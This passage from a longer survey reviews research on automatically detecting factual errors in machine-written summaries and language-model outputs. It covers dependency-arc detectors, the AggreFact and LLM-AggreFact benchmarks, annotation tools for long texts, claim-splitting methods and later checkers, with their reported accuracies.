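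In one reference, about a rugby player identified in the article only as "Lam", this method removed "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018", none of which the article supports. It also kept some words it should have dropped, such as "year" in a two-year contract that the article doesn't support, because "year" is easy to predict after "two". Overall, the method reduced errors without increasing copying. Dropping whole summaries that were hard to predict did not help, perhaps because three or four wrong words in a summary of 20 barely change the average difficulty of its words. Goyal and colleagues no longer needed DAE to choose which words to drop, but they still used it to count the errors.

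Wan and Bansal (2022) also used the 2021 detector in *FactPEGASUS*, where they evaluated their own summarizer by the detector's error rates, another automatic metric and human ratings. They criticized earlier methods, including Goyal and Durrett's, for leaving only a small portion of the data to train on, and repaired the reference summaries instead. For example, if an article mentions only "Arteta", their program shortens "Mikel Arteta" in the reference to match.

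### The AggreFact benchmark

By 2022 researchers had published many detectors, each tested on a different mixture of summaries. Tang and colleagues, including Goyal and Durrett, combined nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. Older systems had produced about 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, and their errors were easier to find. On average, detectors scored around 10 points lower on the newest group, which came from BART, PEGASUS and T5, than on the oldest. A detector could therefore improve its overall score by catching mistakes that current systems no longer made.

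The table gives balanced accuracy on the newest group, with 95% confidence intervals. Each detector used one threshold, set on separate validation data.

| Detector | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 70.2 ± 2.3 | 65.4 ± 4.4 |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 65.0 ± 2.2 | 61.0 ± 3.9 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 63.9 ± 2.4 | 67.8 ± 4.1 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 59.5 ± 2.7 | 70.2 ± 3.2 |
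| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 56.3 ± 2.9 |

DAE was significantly better than every other detector on XSum. It had the advantage of training on human-marked XSum summaries, while SummaC-Conv, for example, had learned from synthetic errors. But those summaries came from older systems and from journalists, so DAE still had to generalize to newer summarizers. QuestEval scored highest on CNN/DM, though its lead over DAE and the other trained detectors was not statistically significant. DAE's weaker result there fits its earlier failure to transfer.

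The XSum result barely tests the rule that one bad arc makes a whole summary nonfactual, because Tang and colleagues averaged DAE's arc scores, as in 2020. DAE also did not lead on every part of the XSum data. With a separate threshold for each detector on each dataset, QuestEval reached 81.4% on the 50 test summaries that Goyal and Durrett had annotated and DAE reached 64.4%, although 50 summaries are too few for a firm comparison.

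DAE was still competitive in 2024, when *FIZZ* compared a new detector with twelve existing ones on the same summaries. DAE had the highest average of the twelve, at 67.8%, while AlignScore, a newer detector trained on several verification tasks, averaged 66.1%. In *FENICE*, Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024) reported the highest average on AggreFact with a detector that splits a summary into short factual claims and checks each one. They argued that DAE's sentence-level comparison suits abstractive summaries poorly because one summary sentence often contains several facts.

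Small differences on AggreFact deserve some caution because the human labels are unreliable. While merging the datasets, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled factual in one dataset and not factual in another, and corrected the labels by hand. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) describes a further check of 101 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the benchmark. A human annotator accepted GPT-4's explanation of the error at least in part in 80 of them, which implies that at least 6% of the benchmark's samples are mislabelled.

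Annotators disagreed even more about the types of error. Tang and colleagues converted four datasets to a shared scheme, which merges entities with other noun phrases and treats most event errors as errors in the predicate (the verb and words closely tied to it). Goyal and Durrett's annotations of XSum summaries by BART contained more intrinsic errors, while those in CLIFF contained more extrinsic noun-phrase errors. That difference might come from the samples, but FRANK and the dataset by Maynez and colleagues had dramatically different proportions for the same XSum summaries. Part of the discrepancy came from the conversion, since FRANK's categories did not map neatly onto the new ones. The 84% agreement on types in 2021 was between two people who had devised the categories together, and other teams divided the errors differently.

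This also makes error types hard to predict automatically. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, trained a model on the merged labels to identify the types of error in a summary. Its F1 score averaged 46% across the types, the highest of the five models they compared, and 35% on summaries from the newest systems.

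## Marking errors in long texts and checking large language models

The 2021 version of DAE was trained on annotated one-sentence summaries. By 2022, language models were condensing whole books into 30 or 40 sentences, but researchers rarely asked people to evaluate texts of that length. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) introduced FALTE (Fine-grained Annotation for Long Text Evaluation), a web tool for such evaluations in which annotators mark error spans one paragraph at a time.

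The researcher running a study first lists the types of error and specifies whether each needs one span or two. An ungrammatical phrase needs one. A repetition needs two, the repeated words and their first occurrence. The researcher also decides where to divide the text. Annotators then follow these steps:

1. Read the first paragraph and highlight a span that contains an error.
2. Choose the type of error.
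3. If the type needs two spans, highlight the second one, in the same paragraph or an earlier one.
4. Add a comment if necessary and save the error.
5. When no errors are left, go on to the next paragraph. The earlier ones stay on the screen.
6. After the last paragraph, submit the whole document.

Annotators can delete errors they have marked, and pointing at a name highlights its other occurrences. An early version asked for the error type before the span, but several workers preferred the reverse. The tool shows one paragraph at a time because earlier research found that workers pay more attention when they see a text in pieces.

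### What the annotators found and missed

In *SNaC* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett used FALTE for a large study of the coherence, not the factuality, of book and film summaries. Annotators compared each passage only with the rest of the summary, so a summary with an invented plot could pass if it made sense as a story. They marked four types of coherence error (unexplained characters, missing background, abrupt changes of scene and contradictions) and three types of language error. One summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* mentioned a Mr. Lorry without explaining who he was, then jumped to the trial of a Mr. Darnay, who was also unexplained.

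The FALTE paper reports 160 documents and the SNaC abstract 150 summaries. The difference is the 10 summaries that the three researchers annotated and used to train the crowdworkers, who annotated the other 150. Three people annotated each summary, and the roughly 9,600 marked errors come from all 160. One paper reports 12 crowdworkers and the other 11, and neither explains the difference.

To justify marking spans, the FALTE paper cites an agreement of 0.19 on whole long documents, against 0.48 on short news summaries (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 0.19 comes from a separate exercise in which three workers rated the overall coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. When workers marked errors instead, their agreement on whether a passage of a few sentences contained a coherence error was 0.69. Part of that gain must come from the easier question, since a yes-or-no judgment on three sentences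 leaves less room for disagreement than a five-point rating of 500 words. Converting the news ratings to yes-or-no judgments too makes the comparison fairer and gives an agreement of 0.49.

Agreement on the exact words varied by error type. It was 0.69 for unexplained characters but only 0.10 for missing background, because readers differ in how much explanation they need. Annotators rarely marked good text, but they missed many errors. Of the words that at least one crowdworker marked as lacking background, a second worker also marked only 11%. Goyal and colleagues therefore kept every error that any of the three annotators had marked, which gave them far more errors than one annotator per text would have.

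The marked summaries also made better training data than artificial errors, as the marked XSum summaries had in 2021. A model trained on them found characters the summaries left unexplained about as well as a person did.

The FALTE paper suggests using the tool for factual errors as well. Annotators would then need to know the source, which for a book summary means reading the book.

### Why the detectors failed on GPT-3

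Until 2022 most summarizers had learned from a dataset such as XSum. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, could summarize an article when simply asked to. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared it with BRIO, the strongest summarizer trained on the standard datasets, and T0, which had learned many tasks, including summarization, from written instructions.

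The team collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, recent enough that none of the systems was likely to have seen them in training. The team asked GPT-3 to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one. Three people read the competing summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. The table shows how often each system won a majority of these votes, with ties allowed.

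| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

Readers who rated BRIO worst on the BBC articles often complained of misleading or incorrect information, which training on XSum is known to cause. They did so even though the team had replaced BRIO's unusable summaries, which it produced for about 30% of the BBC articles.

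Automatic scores did not match readers' judgments. The team had GPT-3 and the trained systems summarize 500 articles from each of four standard datasets, then scored the results. GPT-3's ROUGE scores were far below those of the trained systems, as expected, because GPT-3 had not learned to imitate the reference summaries. More surprisingly, none of the factuality detectors, which compare a summary with its source, ranked the systems as readers had on both CNN and XSum articles. On CNN articles, DAE gave GPT-3 an average score of 0.67, against 0.76 for both BRIO and T0 and 0.82 for PEGASUS, another trained summarizer. On XSum, GPT-3 scored highest, at 0.64, and the others scored between 0.30 and 0.36.

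Goyal and colleagues give two reasons. DAE and FactCC were trained on reference summaries as examples of correct text, so they gave higher scores to summaries that resembled them. The question-answering detectors were not trained this way, but their designers chose the components by testing them on trained summarizers, whose errors were different. They also noticed that systems that reworded the article more tended to score lower. Rewording cannot be the whole explanation, since T0's CNN summaries in the reader study contained as many new words as GPT-3's.

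The evidence against the detectors is partly indirect. Readers were told to check the facts, but they were choosing the summaries they liked, not rating factuality alone. The team relied on its own reading to judge GPT-3's accuracy and "rarely found any factual errors". The study shows that the detectors' scores could not be used to rank GPT-3 against older systems, but it does not measure how often DAE wrongly flagged a correct phrase.

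### From grammatical links to short claims

Large language models also offered a new way to divide a sentence. *WiCE* (2023), by Ryo Kamoi, Goyal, Durrett and colleagues, introduced a dataset of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web pages they cite. The team considered dependency arcs "too fine-grained" for their annotators and had GPT-3.5 split each sentence into short claims instead. One sentence describes a statue of a woman who walks forward with a broken shackle and chain at her feet, commemorating the abolition of slavery. It might be split into claims about the shackle and chain, the walking, and what they commemorate. Each claim is a full sentence, so people can check it without knowing any grammar.

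Workers checked 700 sentences and found that 92.3% of the splits covered everything in the original sentence and that 97.7% of the short claims were faithful to it. Splitting helped automatic checkers. On WiCE, one entailment model's AUROC rose from 79.2% to 83.3% when it judged the short claims separately and combined the scores. AUROC is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported text above an unsupported one, so guessing gives 50%. A larger model gained less on most datasets and lost slightly on one.

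Checking short claims locates errors less precisely than checking arcs. The short claims in WiCE averaged 12 words or pieces of words, and where a claim was only partly supported, annotators marked about a quarter of it as unsupported. If a checker rejects such a claim, the reader still has to find the mistake among mostly accurate words. Kamoi and colleagues included the annotators' marks in WiCE but did not test whether a model could reproduce them.

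*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which Goyal co-wrote, applied the method to summaries of entire novels. To avoid paying people to read books, the researchers hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent novels for pleasure. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, which these readers checked at a total cost of $5,200. The readers accepted about 90% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate of five models. The best automatic checking method, which gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book and one claim at a time, had an F1 score of only 58.2% for finding unfaithful claims. Refuting half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning rather than a single passage. The test of automatic checking included only 69 unfaithful claims from seven books, and the models are now old.

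Goyal also co-wrote *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), in which readers of 67 novels wrote pairs of matching true and false claims about them. GPT-4o, the best of ten models, got 55.8% of the pairs right, while human readers found the task easy.

### Checking against the world

WiCE and FABLES each test a text against a given source. When someone asks a chatbot about a person or a product, there is no such source, and the checker has to find evidence. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took 7,917 names of people, places, products and the like from real conversations with chatbots and asked 15 models for information about each. It checked the answers against up to ten web pages per name from a Google search. The models made more errors about the 52% of names that had no Wikipedia page among the results. Earlier tests built only on Wikipedia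 therefore probably overstated how reliable models were in ordinary use.

Checking against web pages still counts a true claim as an error if none of the ten pages mentions it, as happened with the correct but unmentioned year in the London mayoral summary. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in WiCE are true. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) separates support from truth by testing models separately on grounding in a supplied document, on stored knowledge and on search. Its headline score loses this distinction because it averages these results with those of a fourth test, on images.

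Zhao and colleagues checked the answers with the FActScore procedure, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a text into short claims, retrieves passages for each claim and tests whether the passages support it. FActScore judges small units separately, as DAE does, and uses short claims, as WiCE does, but these similarities alone do not show that it was derived from either. Goyal's own papers do document borrowing from FActScore, since WildHallucinations and FABLES both follow it.

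### Later detectors on the same data

Reuse of her data is easier to trace. *MiniCheck* (2024) cites both DAE papers and introduces LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims and documents that includes WiCE and the news summaries from the newest systems in AggreFact. Liyan Tang led both AggreFact and MiniCheck, so this continued shared work, but other teams soon adopted the collection. *HalluGuard* (2025), for example, used it to test a small model that checks answers against retrieved documents.

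MiniCheck itself departs from two of the earlier findings. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost without splitting sentences into claims, and it learned partly from synthetic data, which had served Goyal and Durrett so badly. The difference lies in how the examples come about:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a correct sentence into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
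3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences in its own words.
4. It writes another document with one sentence left out, so that the original sentence is no longer fully supported.

The error comes from changing the document, while the sentence to be checked stays the same. A detector therefore cannot succeed just by recognizing clumsy wording, which was possible with low-ranked paraphrases. Splitting is still useful despite MiniCheck's result, because it also helps to locate errors.

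By November 2026, the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact were nearly tied. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report an average balanced accuracy of 79.5% for their company's system. It combines the answers of three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, also averaged 79.5% and did better on WiCE (87.1% against 81.9%).

Scores on the news summaries can be roughly compared with those of DAE, which scored 70.2% on XSum and 65.4% on CNN/DM in the AggreFact tests of 2022. The six previously published systems with the highest averages did clearly better on XSum, scoring between 75.5% and 78.6%. On CNN/DM they scored between 63.9% and 67.8%, hardly better than DAE, although GauntletScore reached 76.5%. DAE had the advantage of a threshold set on validation data, and mistakes in the human labels may be lowering every system's score.

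Checkers are still needed because large language models still hallucinate when summarizing a supplied text. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often this happens. In October 2026, the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

### Smaller units again, and true claims that mislead

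LLM-AggreFact scores verdicts on whole claims, so a high rank does not show that a system can locate errors. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) return to units nearly as small as DAE's in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, but express them in plain language. Their method, QASemConsistency, turns each link between a verb or event noun and one of its participants or circumstances into a question and answer. In one example, a summary said that a man had died of measles, while its source said that the cause of death was still unclear. The source supports "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? from measles". FActScore's procedure produces the single claim that the man died of measles and rejects all of it.

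The questions also use "someone" and "something" in place of the summary's other details. This makes an invented detail less likely to spoil the check of an accurate one, a fault that Kamoi and colleagues had found in earlier question-answering metrics.

Three workers judged each of 3,098 question-answer pairs, and their agreement ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 across three kinds of text. Agreement was 0.35 in CLIFF, where annotators highlighted unsupported words freely. Some of the gap is probably because judging ready-made units is easier than choosing where an error begins and ends. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, some links were supported and others were not, so a coarser check would have combined correct and incorrect links. GPT-4o judged individual pairs with a balanced accuracy between 76% and 82%.

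DAE influenced the work of Cattan and colleagues, who compare their method with it and thank Goyal and Durrett for discussions. They object that only people with linguistic training could annotate arcs by hand, and that such methods had therefore learned only from synthetic data. The second point is true of the 2020 version of DAE but not the 2021 version, which learned from words marked by people.

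Checking smaller units does not help when every unit is true. Cattan and colleagues give the example of "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train", which yield the same question-answer pairs but reverse cause and effect. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduced MontageLie, a test made of false stories built by rearranging true statements. Language models that judged whole texts and methods that checked facts one by one all had AUROC scores below 65%. DAE would presumably have the same trouble because it also judges each link separately. Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, also compares the order of events with the source. It beat existing fine-grained methods by more than 8%.

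Goyal still lists the factuality of large language models among her interests, but her 2025 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, do not include a new detector of unsupported text. Several are about whether evaluations can be trusted. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found that language models used as judges agree poorly with people when the systems they compare are close in ability. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) showed that if 10% of the votes on a public leaderboard are careless or malicious, a model's rank can shift by up to five places. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025), which tests whether models can absorb new facts, is the closest to her earlier subject. After further training on texts containing the new facts, models answered fewer than 2% of the questions that required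 reasoning from those facts.
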